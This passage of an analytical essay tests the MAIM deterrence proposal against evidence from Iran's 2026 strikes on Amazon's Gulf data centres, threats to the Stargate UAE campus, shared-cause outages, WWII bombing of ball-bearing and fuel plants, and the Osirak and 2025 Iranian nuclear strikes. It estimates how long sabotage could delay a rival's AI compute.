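An executive at Oracle, another cloud company, told The National that customers now ask about "digital embassies", which could let a country's data move abroad in an emergency and stay under that country's law (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Regulators would have to approve the arrangement for banks and some others.

An AI lab could avoid the worst of these losses cheaply by keeping checkpoints in several distant places. But it would have much more trouble finding computers to continue on than most of Amazon's Gulf customers did. Bahrain and the Emirates are two of Amazon's 39 regions, and a bank's programs take up little of a region, so other regions could probably run them. A frontier lab that lost its main campus would need hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, which others would probably already be using. Amazon's customers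 recovered quickly, which is good evidence that distant backups work but weak evidence that a lab could replace a campus.

### Months of repair

Amazon's expectations for its own recovery got steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon told customers to expect |
|---|---|
| Early March | At least a day |
| By 3 March | A "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No date for either region, and the next update on Bahrain in early 2027 |

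Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* attributes much of the damage to shock waves, fires, flooding from the fire suppression systems and cooling equipment failures. The drones had not levelled the buildings. Amazon stopped billing customers in the Emirati region while it worked on repairs. According to the article, repairs might be slow even during a truce because the fighting could start again at any time and a worldwide chip shortage made replacement parts hard to get.

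In September Amazon was replacing damaged equipment and still trying to recover the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had kept running in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The notice was unchanged on 20 October, more than seven months after the first strike, according to the copy in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*.

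A gigawatt campus takes between one and 3.6 years to build, so repairing a damaged site may not be much faster than building a new one. But repairs in the Gulf were especially prone to delay, because Iran struck again in March, April and July, and Amazon had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had left. After a single act of sabotage in peacetime, an owner could start repairs as soon as the site was safe. However, a campus full of the newest chips would have more to replace than an ordinary cloud site, and its owner would be competing with other buyers for the same parts.

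The Gulf also offers some evidence on whether companies keep building after an attack, which matters more to a country's recovery than the first loss. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs and some supply delays. Oracle opened new sites in the Gulf in the six months before late October, and an Oracle executive was reluctant to say where.

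There are signs of hesitation too. He said that customers were putting off routine purchases but going ahead with strategic ones. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the market had been one of the strongest at the start of the year, but that it was now better to wait and see. Much of the money comes from Gulf governments with strong reasons to keep investing, so private investors elsewhere might react differently.

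### Iran's threats and the Stargate campus

In April Iran threatened a much larger target, the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi led by the Emirati company G42. Its first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. OpenAI and Oracle are among G42's American partners. Iran's armed forces released a video that named the cluster as a possible target and showed a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location wasn't public, but two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was right, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. That supports one premise of the case for MAIM, that rivals can find very large sites.

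The Emirati response supports the critics of MAIM. Four of Reuters' sources expected the campus to become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, with the most sensitive data possibly inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters couldn't establish the cost or duration of the changes. The threat has therefore made a government rethink a giant campus while most of it was still unbuilt, and changing one that is already running would be far harder.

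Iran kept up its pressure in October, when the speaker of its parliament threatened governments, funds and firms in the region that support AI companies he considers complicit in attacks on Iran. OpenAI, which expected to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September, more than a year after announcing its part in the project. The source for this does not attribute it to the war alone, and OpenAI says the project is making good progress.

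Shai Magzimof, whose company builds AI computing sites in Israel, dropped its own plan for one giant site for similar reasons. Magzimof, in *Our first data center security lesson in Israel*, is careful about what spreading out achieves. It reduces the worst single loss, but not necessarily the average loss. Suppose every site has a 10% chance of destruction in a war, and sites fail independently:

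- One 5-gigawatt site: a 10% chance of losing everything, and an average loss of 0.5 gigawatts.
- Five 1-gigawatt sites: a 41% chance of losing at least one, an average loss of 0.5 gigawatts, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 of losing all five.

A country that feared losing its whole AI programme would choose the five sites and pay for five sets of substations, cooling plants and guards. The calculation favours dispersal by assuming that strikes are random, when an attacker could aim at all five sites. But it also leaves out that an attacker with only enough weapons for one site would destroy a fifth as much as by hitting a single campus.

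### Failures with a shared cause

Accidental failures violate the assumption that sites fail independently more often than any other assumption. Magzimof gives the example of four buildings that can fail together because they share a substation or a control system. If the five sites above ran the same software, and it had a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the chance of losing all five would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100.

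Amazon attributes its outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 to a timing error involving two automated programs that update the internet address records for one of its databases. One program deleted a record that was in use, leaving the database with no address. No building was damaged, but every zone in the region depended on that record, so having several zones did not help. Engineers restored the database in about three hours. But many of Amazon's other services had depended on it, and problems with starting new servers and distributing traffic lasted until about 14 hours after the fault began.

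The effects also reached other regions. Some users of Amazon's data warehouse could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because the software checked their identity through a service in Virginia. Servers already running in Virginia kept running, so a training job there might have continued, but one that crashed might not have been able to restart until engineers fixed the fault.

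A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software reached even further. The company sent it to computers running Windows on 19 July 2024. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the software looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed the machine, often again each time it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and CrowdStrike said six days later that 97% of its Windows installations were back online. The update did not affect computers running Linux, which most AI training clusters use. But training clusters also share software, so a fault in a widely used Linux program could affect many of them at once.

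Data centres far apart can fail together for a physical reason if they share a power grid. Magzimof notes that in July 2024 one fault led data centres in Virginia drawing about 1.5 gigawatts to drop off the grid together. Data centres have batteries and generators, so leaving the grid need not stop their work. In April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely in under half a minute. If a training run were spread over many sites on one grid, only the sites' backup power would protect it from a failure like that.

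Long physical damage to one campus sets a lab's schedule back much more than a short outage across all its sites. Suppose a lab has 40% of its compute on one campus and loses that campus for 233 days, the time from the first Gulf strike to 20 October. It loses 0.4 × 233 ≈ 93 days' worth of its total compute, before counting any replacement or borrowed chips. If a software fault stops all its sites for 14 hours, it loses about 0.6 days' worth.

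Neither accident is much of a guide to whether a deliberate attack on shared software could last that long. Amazon and CrowdStrike soon knew which of their own changes had caused the trouble and could reverse them. A lab that found an intruder in the software at all its sites might have to keep its machines off until it had checked every program, and it would not know in advance how long that would take.

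## What attacks on factories and nuclear plants achieved

Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf are little evidence of whether bombing can slow an AI programme, because that was not their aim. States have, however, attacked factories and nuclear plants to slow a rival. In 1943 American bombers hit the German town that made about half of the country's ball bearings, in 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's uranium enrichment sites. All three attacks badly damaged concentrated targets, but how far the rival fell behind depended mostly on what its government did next and on whether the attacker struck again.

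### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines and vehicles turn with little friction, and the German aviation industry alone used 2.4 million a month. Allied planners hoped that cutting off the supply of this one component would stop factories making everything else. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), based on captured German records and interviews with German officials, says that about half of the country's bearings were made in and around Schweinfurt, in Bavaria. *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, 2010) says that five plants there made nearly two-thirds.

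The first raid came on 17 August 1943, and in September Schweinfurt's output was 35% of its old level. The loss to the whole country depends on which figure for concentration is right:

- Schweinfurt made half of German bearings: 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 33% of national output lost.
- Schweinfurt made 65% of them: 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 42% lost.

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, remembered a drop of 38%, which is between the two. By his account, a second raid on 14 October destroyed 67% of the town's production capacity.

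Bearing stocks were enough for only six to eight weeks, and factories that needed bearings sent men to Schweinfurt with knapsacks to collect whatever was ready. The government gave one official first claim on workers and materials. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other kinds of bearings, and the industry spread out to new sites. Recovery was easier because the machines had survived much better than the buildings. More raids followed from February 1944, but by the autumn output had returned to its level before the first raid.

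Bearing production therefore took about a year to recover. But the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found "no evidence" that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production, and Speer agreed that no tank or aircraft had gone unbuilt for lack of bearings. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, explain this with a 1962 study by the economist Mançur Olson. Germany had more bearings than it needed before the raids, so it could save the remaining ones for weapons, and its war economy still had plenty of slack. A country could similarly take chips away from advertising systems and give them to its leading lab.

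### Whether more raids would have worked

Speer thought the Allies had stopped too early. In *Execution and Evaluation*, a chapter of his memoirs, General Haywood Hansell, who helped plan the American air offensive, reports that Speer said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it completely after four. Correll also thinks a sustained effort would have devastated German industry.

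The Americans could not keep up the attacks on Schweinfurt in 1943 because their fighters did not have the range to escort bombers that far. They lost 36 bombers there in August and 60 of 291 in October. At October's loss rate, a crew would have had about a 0.3% chance (0.79²⁵) of surviving a full tour of 25 missions. The bombers did not return for four months, which gave Germany time to disperse production.

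Speer's four-month estimate was a guess about something that never happened, and Olson's argument gives reason to doubt it. Germany first went without the bearings it needed least, so the early losses did little harm. Later losses would have done more harm, but it is hard to say how soon.

Repeated bombing kept output at German fuel plants low, even though workers repaired the plants quickly here too. From May 1944 the Allies bombed the plants that made synthetic fuel, Germany's only source of aviation gasoline. Leuna, the largest, stopped on 12 May and was partly running again about ten days later. The Allies bombed it again on 28 May and attacked it 22 times in all. From the first attack to the end of the war, its output averaged 9% of capacity. Across all the synthetic plants, output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and within six months Germany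 had used up nearly all its stocks.

The Allies dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on Leuna, about 50% more than in the whole campaign against bearings. By then they had escort fighters, and the German air force could no longer resist much. The plants were also so large and complicated that Germany could not easily break them up and move them, although as many as 350,000 people worked on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants.

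The power supply and cooling of a gigawatt AI campus would be as hard to move as a fuel plant, but its chips, like the machine tools at Schweinfurt, could be used in another building if they survived. The German experience supports the argument by MAIM's critics that a rival would have to attack repeatedly to hold down a country's compute. The Allies could keep attacking the fuel plants because they were already fighting a total war.

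### What the first raids gave away

According to *Execution and Evaluation*, American planners decided to attack Schweinfurt before they had long-range escorts because they feared that Germany would notice how exposed the town was and disperse the factories. The raids alarmed the Germans but were too few to destroy the industry, so they caused the dispersal that the planners had wanted to avoid. By the time British bombers joined the attacks in February 1944, the industry had already spread out.

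This is a problem for one of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to their critics, that rivals could begin with mild interference and escalate. Mild interference would also show a lab which parts of its operation to copy or move, and give it time to do so.

Dispersal was a heavy burden for Germany. Harrison and Voth report that Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, using more than 70% of the available construction materials. The scattered factories were less productive, depended more on the railways and had to hold larger stocks. German sources estimated that dispersal alone prevented up to half of the possible output of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

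Hendrycks and Khoja argued that having to protect a project slows it down, but gave no figure. The Messerschmitt estimate is large, and the owner caused that loss while trying to avoid a worse one. It probably overstates the loss dispersal would cause an AI lab that planned ahead, since Epoch AI put the network for its hypothetical 23-site training run at under 0.2% of the cost of the sites and chips. A lab that had to scatter its chips in a hurry, into buildings without enough power or fast links, would be much closer to Germany's position.

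### The Osirak reactor

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for scientific research. Israel believed it was part of a secret weapons programme, and in June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor and other buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear site. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because an attack on a working reactor could cause a meltdown. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges that the raid succeeded on Israel's own terms but could count as a strategic failure in the longer term.

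The target was a single reactor that Iraq had bought from abroad, as concentrated as a target could be. It is still disputed whether losing the reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. The best argument that it did is that Iraq then had to take a harder and slower route to a weapon, and ten years later it still did not have one.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who used new Iraqi sources, agrees about the harder route but argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid also led Iraq to take it. Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack, she writes, and started one because of it. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on that research, adds that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting before 1981 and that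 the reactor was badly suited to making weapons. Iraq would probably also have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had made plutonium illegally.

The dispute turns on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Two invented histories show how much depends on this, taking 1992 as the year in which Iraq would have had a bomb after the raid:

- Without the raid, Saddam Hussein uses the reactor for weapons and has a bomb in 1989. The raid delayed him by three years.
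- Without the raid, he starts a serious effort only in 1986 and needs ten years. He has a bomb in 1996, so the raid brought it forward by four.

Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence of what Iraq did after the 1981 attack, but it can't show what Saddam would have decided without the attack. The war with Iran, which lasted from 1980 to 1988, might have persuaded him to want a bomb anyway.

Israel never attacked the new programme. A hidden effort is harder to find and hit than a known reactor, so a raid like this one may work only once. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can halt a programme temporarily but can also push it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

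### Iran's enrichment sites

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, and by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms at 60%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that this could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined later that month, using 30,000-pound bombs that could reach underground targets. Between them, they hit Iran's main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Official estimates of the damage varied widely.

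| Who made the estimate | Date in 2025 | Setback to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 23 June | Under six months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | "Many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | Able to enrich again in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years |

The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* includes all of these estimates except the first, which came from a leaked report. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, also said Iran would need years to rebuild the three sites. A Pentagon spokesman later narrowed the department's range to "probably closer to two years", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*.

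Part of the disagreement was about what had been delayed. Gabbard was talking about rebuilding three plants, the Israeli commission about the ability to build weapons, and Grossi about running some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran could have needed years to rebuild the plants but only months to get some centrifuges running. The argument about AI sites involves the same confusion, because people use "delay" for both an interrupted training run and a postponed capability.

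The estimates also rested on different beliefs about what had survived. The leaked report said that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the American strikes and that its centrifuges were largely intact, according to The Week's *Iran nukes program set back months, early intel suggests*. Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests* (2025) describes it as a preliminary five-page document. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stressed that it was a "low confidence" assessment, Fortune reported. But he was defending President Trump's claim that the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme, and neither side was neutral.

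### What became known later

Grossi told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had not identified any work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Those 16 months are already much longer than the shortest estimates of the delay. The estimates could still be right, because Grossi had said only that Iran could start enriching again within months, and Iran may have chosen not to.

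The 16 months also cover more than one round of strikes. The United States and Israel attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, so the effect of the first round alone can be observed for only about eight months. Even during those months, Iran had strong reason to expect another attack if it rebuilt in the same places.

The IAEA also knows much less than it did before the strikes. Its inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and it can't say where the 440.9 kilograms of uranium are now. It has never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan that the strikes targeted, but nobody has confirmed its location or condition, according to a Reuters report cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*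 (Weiss, 2026).

The bombs may have wrecked the new plant and buried the uranium, or Iran may still have both. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that inspectors' inability to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. The setback to the known sites is long and still growing, but the setback to Iran's ability to make a weapon could be anywhere from small to very large.

Iran refuses to let inspectors back into the damaged sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met. Its deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the agency's motive, an inspector's account of what survived would help an attacker decide whether to strike again, so the victim of an attack has a good reason to keep inspectors out.

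Under MAIM, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But when attackers carried out that threat in Iran, they lost the inspections that already existed. An attack on an AI campus could have the same result, and the attacker might then know less about the surviving chips than it had known about the campus.

### Where the comparison breaks down

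The United States Strategic Bombing Survey warned against assuming that what worked or failed in Europe would do so under other conditions. AI differs from the older targets in several ways, some of which favour the attacker and others the defender.

The factories in Taiwan that make and package most AI chips are a closer equivalent of Schweinfurt than an AI campus is, because Schweinfurt made a component and a campus uses components made elsewhere. If those factories stopped, a country's existing chips would keep working for years, whereas Germany had only a few weeks' supply of bearings in stock. The loss would still affect the race between countries, because each country's computing power would stop growing.

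An attack on a campus also destroys part of a stock of AI chips that factories are rapidly adding to. Germany lost about 40% of its bearing output and needed a year to get back to its old rate of production. If a country lost 40% of its AI chips and new chips kept arriving on schedule, its stock a year later would be little more than a month behind where it would have been without the attack.

Trained models are also easier to preserve through an attack than enriched uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% took years to produce, and each kilogram can be in only one place. A lab can keep copies of its model on several continents at almost no cost. Its methods would also survive if its researchers did, just as Iraq's nuclear knowledge survived the loss of its reactor. But rivals can copy models and methods too, which could help them catch up while the lab is short of chips.

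Shorter delays might be enough to matter in AI, however. Israel wanted to keep Iraq and Iran from having a bomb for many years, and a delay of a few months would not have justified the risk of an attack. American models have recently led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so a delay that would have been too short in Iran could erase that lead.

The victim of an attack on AI campuses might also be less able to respond by expanding its effort. Iraq could expand its nuclear weapons effort after 1981 because that effort had been small. Germany's arms production tripled during the bombing partly because its economy had been far from fully mobilised. The United States has less slack of that kind in AI, because it already invests heavily in data centres and chip factories can't expand quickly.

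Finally, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when its plants were bombed, and Germany never built any. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, and the United States and Israel returned to Iran's nuclear sites within nine months. A state that had sabotaged an American or Chinese campus once would have to risk nuclear war to keep attacking it.
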